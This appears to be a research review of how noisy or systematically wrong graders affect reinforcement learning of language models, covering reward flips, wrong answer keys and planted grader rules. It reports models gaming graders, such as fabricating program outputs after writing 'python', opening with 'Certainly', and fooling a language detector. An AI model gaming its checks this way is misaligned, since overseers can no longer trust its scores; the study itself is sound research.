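Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, tend to err by accepting wrong programs. Giving HumanEval, a coding benchmark, 80 times as many tests lowered models' measured success rates by up to 19–29%. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. Language models can write extra tests to catch more wrong programs, but in one study 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference solution.

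Even a faultless checker can give wrong grades if the problem statement or answer key is wrong. The proof checker Lean verifies that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement correctly translates the original problem. One audit of five formal-proof benchmarks listed 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that were impossible to prove. In the coding benchmark HumanEval, about 11% of the reference solutions are wrong.

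The error rates that Gupta and Joshi report can be turned into Youden's index, $J$, which sets how strongly grading errors weaken the training signal:

| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model on MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on other test sets | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

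The rule-based matcher does best here because the answers are short and can be checked against a definite key. On general science questions, rule-based matchers accepted only 35% to 58% of correct answers.

These rates do not separate random error from repeatable error. A language model that accepts a third of wrong answers might accept the same third every time or a different third in each run. Some errors clearly recur. Single symbols and stock openings, with no answer, raised the average false positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o, both older models. Training experiments are needed to show what happens when a policy discovers such an opening.

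A single error rate can also hide large differences between problems. One model verifier rejected 0.6% of right answers to the easiest quarter of problems but 49% of right answers to the hardest quarter. Training on its verdicts would give the policy the weakest signal on the problems where it has the most to learn.

### Where the variation comes from

Re-grading exposes only what changes between one grading and the next. The middle column below assumes that the same pipeline grades the same saved output again:

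| Source of variation | Does re-grading expose it? | Another way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling of the judge's words | Yes | |
| Batching on the server | Yes, if the batches differ | |
| Wording of the judge's prompt | No | Reword the prompt |
| Order of the answers | Only if the pipeline shuffles them | Swap the answers |
| Other rules in the list | No | Grade each rule alone |
| Judge's version | Only if the version changes | Grade a fixed set with both versions |
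| Load on the test machine | Yes, if the load varies | |
| Seed used to train a reward model | No | Train several reward models |
| Seed used to train the model under test | No | Repeat that training |
| Wrong answer key or faulty rule | No | Check a sample independently |

Sampling is the most obvious source of inconsistency when a language model grades. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word and usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different early word can lead it to a different argument and then a different score. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most probable word, so it should give the same score each time it grades the same answer.

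A model judge's output often still varies at temperature zero because of how servers handle requests. A server processes several users' requests together, and the size of that batch can affect the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can change the total slightly. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A difference this small changes the model's choice of word only when two words are almost equally probable, but the rest of the text can then change too. Yorke cites a study that found no variation at temperature zero when researchers ran open-weight judges on their own machines.

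Longer outputs give such divergences more chances to occur. In Yorke's experiment, outcomes changed on 18% to 21% of reruns when GPT-4.1 explained its reasoning first, but on only 2% to 7% when it gave a bare verdict. The bare verdicts were more consistent but not necessarily better. The shorter prompts also dropped other instructions, and the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5% with one of them, so some of the extra consistency may come from calling more pairs equal.

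The wording of the judge's prompt also affects its grades. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions. Rerunning either prompt unchanged altered about 20% of outcomes, so the new wording accounted for only 6.7 percentage points of the difference. The overall score moved by half a point.

The order of the answers has a similar effect. A judge that favours whichever answer comes first makes a repeatable error if the order is fixed, and a random error if the pipeline shuffles the answers each time. Grading both orders and averaging, as Yorke did, removes the effect of a constant preference for one position.

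A new version of a judge model can apply the same scale very differently. On 183 randomly chosen ICLR submissions, Claude Opus 4.6 put 62% in the top half of the scale, while Opus 5.5 put 10% there, and no paper moved up. Rerunning either version on two dozen papers moved only one paper between halves.

Guo traced part of the change to the written reviews. After the reviews were rewritten to remove evaluative language, those from the later version listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, up from 12 for the earlier version. Another model rated most of the weaknesses in both sets as supported by the paper's text, so invented faults alone do not explain the increase.

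A new grader version that was uniformly harsher would do little harm within a training group, where one version grades all the outputs. It would do more harm in a loop that compared a candidate's score from the new version with the incumbent's stored score from the old one. The loop would reject good changes until it regraded the incumbent with the new version.

Grading programs can also be inconsistent when their results depend on the machine. For example, a correct program that takes 1.9 seconds on an idle computer may fail a two-second limit when other jobs are running. The problem is greater when the score is the program's speed, because every measurement then depends on what else the machine is doing.

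Reward models vary with the training seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. The ten reward models that Banerjee and Gopalan trained on the same data disagreed by chance, but each one would repeat its own errors.

The other source of noise is the model under test. A loop that tries to improve a training recipe has to train a model with each recipe before it can grade the result. A lucky seed may produce a better model from a worse recipe. Grading that model a hundred times would measure it precisely but would not show that the seed was lucky, so the loop would have to train again with new seeds.

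## Training experiments with random errors added to the reward

To isolate the effect of random error, researchers start with a task that has a trusted checker, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programs with unit tests. During training, they flip a known share of the checker's grades at random, so that some correct outputs earn 0 and some incorrect ones earn 1. They then test the trained model with the unaltered checker. Everything else stays the same, so any difference between runs comes from the flips or from random variation in training.

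The effect of random reward flips depends heavily on two design choices. A flip can apply to one output or to every output for a prompt. When a problem comes up again, the experimenters can draw new flips, which lets the errors cancel, or reuse the old ones, which amounts to giving the problem a wrong answer key.

### Flipped questions in mathematics

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems, with four answers to each problem. To add errors, they reversed the rewards of all four answers on a randomly chosen share of the problems. With clean rewards, Qwen-2.5-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.9%. With rewards reversed on 40% of problems, it still reached 72.0%. At 50%, where the reward carries no information about correctness, training collapsed.

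The smaller Qwen-2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips, though it learned more slowly. But Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to zero when the reward was flipped on 30% of problems. At that rate, Youden's index ($J$) is 0.4, and the theory predicts slower learning but no collapse.

The training method may have contributed. Lv and colleagues used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which a second network predicts the reward and an answer's advantage is its reward minus that prediction. If all four answers to a question are wrong and a flip turns their rewards to 1, PPO can reinforce all four, whereas a group-relative method would make no update because the rewards are equal. A weak model produces many groups of four wrong answers.

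The published curves cover 150 steps, by which point accuracy had levelled off. At 128 problems per step, those steps used at most 19,200 of the 57,000 training problems. With ordinary shuffling, no problem would have come up twice, so the errors could cancel only across different problems.

A second experiment in the same paper suggests that the model learned less from the noisy reward than the rise from 5% to 72% implies. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for phrases such as "First I need to" without checking its answers. Accuracy still peaked at 70.2%, then fell as the reasoning grew so long that the model ran out of room to finish. Peak accuracy was 5.6 points higher with the clean checker, but only 1.8 points higher with the checker that had 40% flips. By this comparison, the flips removed about two thirds of the gain from checking answers. The comparison is rough because the phrases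 came from the outputs of a model trained on clean rewards and each figure is the highest point of a curve.

Qwen models may also have seen the MATH-500 benchmark before. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics version, gained 21.4 points on it from random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Given the first 60% of each problem, the same model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated calculations produced steady improvement with correct rewards, but slight, unstable gains at best with random or wrong ones.

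Memorised problems can't fully explain the tolerance that Lv and colleagues found, because training collapsed when 50% of rewards were flipped. But memorisation makes the small loss at 40% weaker evidence that training would tolerate as many flips on problems new to the model.

### Code generation at different values of J

Rad and colleagues varied $J$ directly. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,239 Python problems, with eight programs per problem and no KL penalty, and tested it on 594 other problems. Each setting had five runs of 1,410 steps (two passes through the data). They drew a new random flip for every program, so the errors did not repeat when a problem came up again.

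The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the test problems on the first attempt. Training changed that as follows:

| $J$ | Wrong programs accepted | Right programs rejected | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
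| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% | −12.6 |

In the two settings with a $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. This fits the sample requirements derived earlier. When only 12.8% of programs are correct, a checker that rejects 70% of the correct ones needs about 3.7 times as many samples as a perfect checker to give an equally clear signal. A checker that accepts 70% of the wrong programs needs about 19 times as many.

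Rad and colleagues instead link the difference to their result on late training, where mistakes disappear faster if the grader never rejects a correct output. By that result, the checker with only false positives should have done better, but it did worse. The result also concerns models that are nearly always right, while the models in this experiment solved at most a fifth of the problems.

The collapse at a $J$ of −0.1 was faster than the theory predicts. At the starting accuracy, the equation predicts that this model should unlearn about 30% as fast as the model trained with the 70% false positive checker learns. Instead, it lost 12.6 points in the time the other model gained 1.8. One possible reason is that a deteriorating model writes longer outputs. The training software gave zero reward to any output it cut off, which may have added false negatives and lowered $J$ further.

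### Single outputs and whole groups

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether it matters how errors are grouped. They used 374 short Python problems for training and 90 for validation, each with three unit tests. The model wrote 16 programs per problem, and a program's reward was the share of tests it passed.

They flipped test results in four patterns, each with a probability of 10%. The figures below are the average rewards on the validation problems, according to the clean tests, after about 260 steps:

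| What each flip reverses | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean rewards) | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| One test result for one program | 0.852 | 0.864 |
| All test results for one program | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| One test's results for all 16 programs | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All test results for all 16 programs | 0.883 | 0.895 |

Flipping rewards for single programs lowered scores by 2 to 5 points, while flipping them for the whole group lowered scores by at most 1.5 points. The exact sizes of these drops are uncertain because most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs. Lv and colleagues had expected single flips to do less harm. They chose to flip whole questions because they thought flipping single outputs would slow training but have "minimal impact on the model's final performance".

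The effect of a whole-group flip on GRPO is easy to derive. Suppose four programs earn rewards of 1, 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The mean is 2/3 and the standard deviation is 1/3, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A flip replaces each reward $r$ with $1-r$, giving 0, 0, 2/3 and 2/3. The mean is now 1/3, the standard deviation is still 1/3, and the advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. In general, the flip reverses every program's difference from the mean and leaves the spread unchanged, so it turns each advantage $A$ into $-A$. If it happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

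$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

When 10% of rewards are flipped, the average update is 80% as large as it would be without errors. At 40% it is 20% as large, and at 50% it is zero. At any rate below 50%, the average update still points in the right direction. Clipping complicates this once the policy has moved away from the version that wrote the outputs, because it treats positive and negative advantages differently.

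Flipping single outputs and flipping whole groups both change the average reward to $p+(1-2p)r$. The two differ when GRPO compares the outputs in a group. If all 16 programs are correct, a whole-group flip leaves their rewards equal and produces no update. Independent flips at 10% produce an update in about 81% of such groups, and that update reflects only grading error.

Flipping each grade independently also weakens the signal in groups that contain both right and wrong outputs. In a large group with pass/fail grading where 90% of outputs are right, a 10% chance of flipping all the grades together leaves 80% of the average gap in advantage between right and wrong outputs. A 10% chance of flipping each grade independently leaves only about 62%, because the right outputs that are marked wrong increase the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

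### How much noise whole groups tolerate

Plesner and colleagues also raised the rate of whole-group flips to 50% for Qwen3 8B, with three to six runs per rate. Averaging the evaluations at steps 239 and 259 gives these results:

| Groups flipped | Average advantage, relative to clean | Validation reward | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
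| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |

The estimated losses are below 1 point at flip rates up to 20% and reach 2 points at 30%. But the interval at 20% includes a loss of nearly 3 points, so the experiment doesn't establish that this much noise is harmless. The intervals cover differences between training runs scored on the same 90 validation problems, and a fresh set of problems would add uncertainty.

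Losses this small are plausible even though the average update at 30% flips is less than half as large as the clean one. The clean run's progress had slowed well before the end, so a noisy run had time to catch up. Each problem also came up about 33 times in 260 steps, with new flips drawn every time, so a problem that pushed the model the wrong way once would usually push it the right way the next time. The result therefore doesn't show what would happen with a checker that gets the same problems wrong throughout training.

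An output without a proper code block earned −0.25 regardless of the random flips, so training consistently favoured finishing answers in the right format. Before training, Qwen3 8B had an average reward of 0.487, and early outputs often reached the length limit before giving an answer. Even with 50% flips, its average peak reward rose to 0.599, but its average reward had fallen to 0.355 by the last two evaluations, with large differences between runs. The records don't show how much of the gain came from formatting rather than programming, so the tolerance for noise in the correctness reward alone may be lower than the table suggests.

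There is less evidence from other settings. On graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 0.540 before training and peaked at 0.600 with clean rewards, 0.604 with 5% flips and 0.603 with 30% flips. Each peak comes from a single run with a variant of GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B, which had collapsed in the mathematics experiments, was unstable on the Python problems even with clean rewards, and its validation reward fell from a peak of 0.658 to 0.505 by the end of training. Noise did not clearly lower the peak, which ranged from 0.643 to 0.678 across the noise rates tested.

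### Models in place of the checker

Artificial reward flips occur at known rates and have no pattern for the policy to learn. To test a real grader, Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass them. Qwen3 8B reached a peak validation reward of 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge from the same family, compared with 0.900 for clean training.

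The run with the smaller judge peaked after about 40 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the rewards from the judge kept rising. This was worse than flipping 40% of groups at random. Both judges recognised more than 90% of correct programs. The programs the smaller judge accepted were less often correct, but this rate also depends on how many correct programs the policy writes, and each judge graded a different policy. With only one run per judge, the experiment can't show which property of the smaller judge caused the decline.

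The judges ran at temperature zero, so most of their errors would probably recur if they graded the same program again. The experimenters redrew the artificial flips but not these errors.

Lv and colleagues made a similar comparison on open-ended questions, using reward models that were right about 85%, 75% and 65% of the time on a validation set. Because each reward model was fixed, it repeated its errors. After training, another model judged the trained models' answers to 200 questions. Training with the 85% reward model gave a net win rate only 4% higher than with the 75% one, but about 25% higher than with the 65% one. The reward models differed in the spread of their scores as well as in accuracy. The least accurate model's scores clustered near the middle of the scale and had about a third of the variance of the most accurate model's scores.

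### Whether more samples make up for noise

According to the "rate, not fate" theory, noise delays learning without changing where it ends. In *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, an ICML workshop paper, Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra computation makes up for the delay. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. They varied the false positive and false negative rates independently, each from 0 to 50%, and used 8, 16 or 32 outputs per problem.

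Rewards were flipped at random, independently for each output. Training lasted one pass through the data, so no problem came up twice and the errors could not repeat. Each setting was run once.

More outputs improved accuracy at all noise levels, but the gap between noisy and clean training remained. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude that computation can't replace a better checker. Their summary formula for the larger model adds 3.4 points for every doubling of the number of outputs, whatever the error rates, so it can't show the gap narrowing.

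Another set of runs, with equal rates of both errors, suggests that sampling more outputs per problem can offset noise in the reward. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached better final accuracy with 64 outputs per problem and 30% of rewards flipped than with 4 outputs and clean rewards. For the smaller model, 64 outputs made up for 40% flips. In theory, when half of the outputs are right, offsetting the noise takes about 6 times as many outputs at 30% flips and 25 times as many at 40%, so the sixteen-fold increase in these runs is roughly in line with the theory.

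The paper also concludes that false negatives do more harm than false positives, the opposite of what Rad and colleagues found. In the fitted formulas, however, false negatives are worse for the larger model at nearly all combinations of error rates, but false positives are worse for the smaller model at nearly all of them. With clean rewards and 8 to 32 outputs, the formulas predict a final accuracy of 61% to 68% for the larger model and 40% to 53% for the smaller one.

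This roughly fits the theory, in which the more harmful kind of error switches from false positives to false negatives once half of the outputs are right. It would also explain the result for Python programs, most of which were wrong. But the formulas are only approximate. The one for the larger model implies that flipping 20% of all verdicts would raise accuracy by 7 points, probably because a quadratic curve poorly fits accuracy that stays level and then drops.

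Plesner and colleagues also tried to compare the two kinds of error, but their design could not separate them. For each group of programs, they decided at random whether to turn all passes into failures and, separately, whether to turn all failures into passes. Making only one of these changes gives every tested program in the group the same reward, so they can't be compared, and making both reverses the comparison. Swapping the two error rates therefore leaves the training signal essentially unchanged.

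The remaining gap does not refute "rate, not fate". In the equation that Rad and colleagues derived, the average speed of learning depends on $J$ but not on the number of outputs per problem, and larger groups mainly reduce the random movement around the average path. After the same number of updates, a noisy run should therefore still be behind, even with unlimited outputs per problem. Testing the prediction requires training for more steps.

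Mitsuhashi and colleagues stopped training after one pass because the training reward had levelled off, but noise makes progress harder to see in that reward. With 30% of rewards flipped, a 5-point rise in true accuracy raises the average training reward by only 2 points. Their curves show that noisy runs needed considerably more steps to reach their final accuracy.

They also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. With such a penalty, the theory predicts that noise will lower final accuracy, and generating more outputs per problem or training longer would not remove that loss.

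El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points when they randomly flipped rewards. Gupta and Joshi attribute these losses to a fixed budget and a KL penalty. The runs also left out clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised the result with noisy rewards by about 6 points, so the training set-up accounts for part of the loss.

None of the experiments confirms "rate, not fate" either. After 1,410 steps, the runs of Rad and colleagues with a $J$ of 0.7 were still 2.2 points behind the clean ones, and the researchers say they are agnostic about where longer training would end. The mathematics runs with 40% flips had no KL penalty and levelled off about 4 points below the clean peak. That could be a real ceiling or the very slow final approach that the theory predicts when a grader sometimes rejects right answers, and 150 steps are too few to tell which.

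## Training experiments with errors that repeat

Training on a grader that always makes the same mistake still raises the scores it gives, as we would expect if optimisation needed only consistent measurement. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with a reward of 1 for any answer that contained the word "python" and 0 for any other. The reward did not depend on whether an answer was right, but it was perfectly repeatable. After 20 steps, more than 99% of the model's answers used Python code, so it earned the reward almost every time.

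Rewarding a behaviour can make the answers better or worse, depending on how that behaviour relates to doing the task well. To test this, researchers again start with a trusted checker, but make it err by a fixed rule instead of at random.

### Planted rules in an arithmetic task

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such answers exactly, so the researchers could deliberately add errors to the reward and still track true accuracy. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four answers per problem. No problem appeared twice, so the errors could repeat only by following a rule about what an answer looked like or how close it was to the correct one.

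Afterwards, each model answered 500 new problems 16 times each. The figures are the percentages of right answers:

| What the grader gets wrong | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Nothing | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a certain formula mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
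| Rejects right answers that lack that mark | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with the word "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output with the word "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues sort the outcomes into delay, plateau and collapse. Random errors and repeatable false negatives mostly delayed learning, though OLMo3-7B was still 13.5 points behind when the grader rejected half of its right answers at random. Repeatable false positives caused the plateaus and the collapse. The general pattern was the same across three seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model.

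The plateaus arose because the reward stopped distinguishing better answers from worse ones. The grader that accepted near misses was accepting almost every output by about step 50. The four answers to a problem then usually earned the same reward, so the algorithm had no difference to learn from. The models had learned to get close to the right answer, and getting it exactly right earned no extra reward. With the other rule, they learned to open with "Certainly" and then do mostly correct arithmetic, but the arithmetic no longer affected the reward.

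Even the plateaus may overstate how much arithmetic the models learned. Lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.6 raised the untrained Qwen model's score from 20.6% to 53.3%. Most of the rise to 64.3% during training under the "Certainly" rule could therefore come from the model's output becoming less random.

The word "python" came with a harmful habit. The models wrote a short program and made up its output because they could not run it. One made-up output for the problem above was −33.054, but the right answer is 79.637.

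This collapse does not fit the theory that the sign of Youden's index ($J$) decides the direction of training. The "python" rule never rejects a right answer, so $J$ equals 1 minus the share of wrong answers that contain the word, and it can't fall below zero. Under the equation that Rad and colleagues derived, training should make progress or, at worst, stand still. A likely reason for the failure is that writing "python" is a single habit that earns reward on every problem, while each right answer has to be worked out afresh, so training can spread the habit much faster than it can teach arithmetic.

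### Why the error rate does not predict the outcome

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between plateau and collapse with a quantity they call conditional advantage. Let $S_t$ be the set of outputs that contain a pattern $t$, and let $A^*_i$ be the advantage that a perfect grader would give output $i$. Then

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A^*_i$$

Suppose two of four answers are right, so the four true advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A phrase that occurs in both right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of +1/3, while a phrase that occurs in one right answer and both wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −1/3. A positive value means that outputs with the phrase tend to be better than others for the same problem.

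The second factor is how often the pattern occurs before training. The researchers picked about 60 three-token phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo3-7B's outputs and ran a separate training for each, with a grader that accepted any output containing that phrase. Four of the runs show how the two factors combine:

| Phrase the grader always accepts | Share of outputs at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
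|---|---|---|---|
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |

The first two phrases have almost the same conditional advantage, but one did no harm and the other destroyed the model's accuracy. Under the "reason step by" rule, the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

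A likely reason the phrase's starting frequency matters is that its advantage shrinks as the policy learns the task. An output with the accepted phrase always earns 1, while other outputs earn 1 only if they are right. An output with the phrase therefore earns 0.8 more on average when 20% of the others are right, but only 0.1 more when 90% are. A phrase that accompanies wrong answers must spread before the policy learns the task. If it starts out rare, the policy may learn to answer correctly first, which makes the phrase rarer still and leaves little to gain from it. A phrase that accompanies right answers spreads along with them even if it starts out rare, and the run then reaches a plateau.

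Neither factor depends on the grader alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" in the arithmetic experiment, so the rule that ruined the other models didn't harm it. In the experiment by Shao and colleagues, rewarding the same word improved the mathematics scores of the Qwen2.5-Math models. Writing code helped those models even though they couldn't run it. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 49.4% to 64.4%, but the same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%.

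A grader can become more harmful when its error rate falls. Suppose the right answer is 100 and the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110. Cutting the range to 100 to 110 removes half of the false positives, but the wrong answers it still rewards are all too high, whereas the full range rewards high and low guesses equally. When Egashira and colleagues removed either half of the range, final accuracy was lower than with the full range, especially for OLMo3-7B.

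An audit before training would have ranked these two graders in the wrong order. Conditional advantage might do better, but computing it requires a perfect grader and a guess about which pattern to look for.

Repeatable false negatives are usually less dangerous because a policy can learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the grader rejected every right answer written in English, and at first nearly all the right answers were in English. Qwen3-1.7B switched to Chinese and then learned the arithmetic. OLMo3-7B learned to make the language detector misclassify its English. A policy can't learn to avoid random rejections, which may be why OLMo3-7B lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its right answers at random but only 0.5 when the grader rejected those with the formula mark. A policy can avoid repeatable rejections only if the grader accepts some other form of right answer, so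 a checker that rejected every answer in a whole subject would teach the policy nothing about that subject.

### False positives that occur only part of the time

Egashira and colleagues also tested graders that accepted wrong outputs containing the planted word only 80% or 50% of the time, instead of every time. At 80%, the "python" rule severely delayed training but no longer caused a complete collapse. The Qwen model's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither model exploited the rule, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect grader.

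A comparison of average rewards accounts for this. Suppose the grader accepts a share $q$ of wrong outputs that contain "python". Since nearly all outputs with made-up program results are wrong, they earn about $q$ on average, while other outputs earn their accuracy, $a$. The word pays only while $q$ is greater than $a$:

- If $q$ is 1, the word pays throughout training.
- If $q$ is 0.8, it stops paying once the other outputs are more than 80% right, which is close to the best these models achieved.
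- If $q$ is 0.5, it stops paying once they are more than 50% right, so the word has to take over early or not at all.

Adding "Certainly" has a different effect because it doesn't reduce accuracy. If the grader accepts wrong answers containing the word with probability $q$, a policy with accuracy $a$ that uses it gets an average reward of $a+(1-a)q$. This is more than $a$ for any positive $q$, so the word should spread even if the grader accepts it only occasionally. Once every output contains it, right answers get a reward of 1 and wrong ones get $q$ on average. The difference is $1-q$, which is zero if the grader always accepts the word and 0.5 if it does so half the time. In the second case the policy can keep learning, but more slowly. In the experiments, training under this rule did improve as $q$ fell.

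Gupta and Joshi say the half-time rule was harmless because the conditional advantage was too low. But conditional advantage depends on a perfect grader's verdicts, so changing how often the flawed grader errs doesn't affect it. The change affected the average reward for the trick instead.

This is one way an inconsistent grader can be safer than a consistent one, but the protection comes from the lower average mark, not the randomness. A grader that always gave "python" outputs half a mark would create the same average incentive.

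### Wrong answer keys

An error in an answer key rewards a particular wrong answer to one problem, unlike a rule about wording, which applies to every problem. Researchers disagree about how much harm such errors do.

Shao and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-7B answer each training problem 64 times and used its most common answer as the answer key. They kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. After 300 steps of training on these keys, accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct keys. Models outside the Qwen family almost never showed these gains.

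They suggest two reasons why wrong keys could help. Many wrong answers are close to the truth, so the reasoning that leads to them is largely sound. A wrong key also partly rewards format, because an output earns nothing unless it reaches an answer the checker can read.

The experiment shows that training on wrong answer keys can raise a benchmark score substantially, but it doesn't show that the model learned mathematics from them. In the same experiments, random rewards raised the model's score almost as much. In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute that gain to clipping, which can reinforce habits a model already has, and warn that such gains need not reflect "genuine capability improvements". *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the effect of random rewards depends on both the starting model and the prompt. In its tests with random rewards on meaningless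 strings of tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came first.

The starting score of 49.4% was probably also too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reproduced the gain from wrong keys in Qwen2.5-Math-7B but found that the test's chat format substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy. Some of the gain from any reward may therefore come from the model learning the format. On AIME 2025 problems, which are newer than the models, correct keys had a clear advantage over other rewards, which changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

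Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that some of the supposedly wrong keys were correct, including 8 in a random sample of 20. Some problems had several valid answers but only one in the original key, and in other cases the checker had failed to recognise the same answer in a different form. They then used GPT-5 Pro to list every valid answer to each problem, compared the supposedly wrong keys with these lists, and checked samples by hand. They removed 16.4% of the data, which left 12,769 problems.

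Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the remaining wrong keys gave accuracy 8.5 to 10 points lower than training on correct ones, and no higher than rewarding format alone. The drop in accuracy grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were. When the model had several attempts at each problem, the share of problems it solved was up to 6.1 points lower than before training.

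The two results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. On MATH-500, models trained with wrong keys scored 5 points lower than those trained with correct ones for Shao and colleagues, and 9 points lower for Zhu and Kang. If the loss grows in proportion to the share of wrong keys, mixing 16.4% correct keys back in should explain only about 1.6 points of the 4-point difference between the two results. Differences in the training set-up, or chance, may explain the rest. The cleaning gives a better estimate of the harm, but it doesn't contradict the finding that this model's benchmark score can rise when it is trained on rewards with little or no correct information.

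The effect of a wrong key also depends on whether the policy ever produces the answer in it. If it never does, every output for that problem earns 0 and the algorithm makes no update. If it does, training reinforces the wrong answer. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two cases by training Qwen3-4B on 800 problems. In one set of runs the wrong keys were strings the model was unlikely to write, and in the other they were wrong answers that it had just given. Before training, it averaged 24.8% on six mathematics benchmarks. Afterwards it scored:

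| Share of wrong keys | Answers the model is unlikely to give | Answers the model gives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

At 50%, the two kinds of wrong key were almost equally harmful. At 90%, the model still improved with the first kind but ended below its starting point with the second.

Youden's index roughly predicts this. If a share $w$ of the keys is wrong and a wrong output matches a wrong key with probability $m$, the grader accepts right outputs at a rate of $1-w$ and wrong ones at a rate of $wm$, so

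$$J=1-w(1+m)$$

If the model can't produce the wrong answers that appear in the keys, then $m$, the share of wrong outputs that match, is 0, and $J$ is still 0.1 when 90% of the keys are wrong. If the model can produce those answers and 50% of the keys are wrong, $J$ stays positive unless every wrong output matches the key. With 90% wrong keys, $J$ turns negative once more than 11% of wrong outputs match.

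By the same formula, $J$ was negative in Zhu and Kang's run with only wrong keys, but the trained model did slightly better on single attempts than the untrained one. Wrong answers to different problems have little in common, so the policy may have learned no general wrong habit from them, while habits such as finishing with a readable answer carried over to new problems. Training with random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as keys left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting accuracy. The model rarely matched such a key, and when it did, the reward almost always went to a bad answer.

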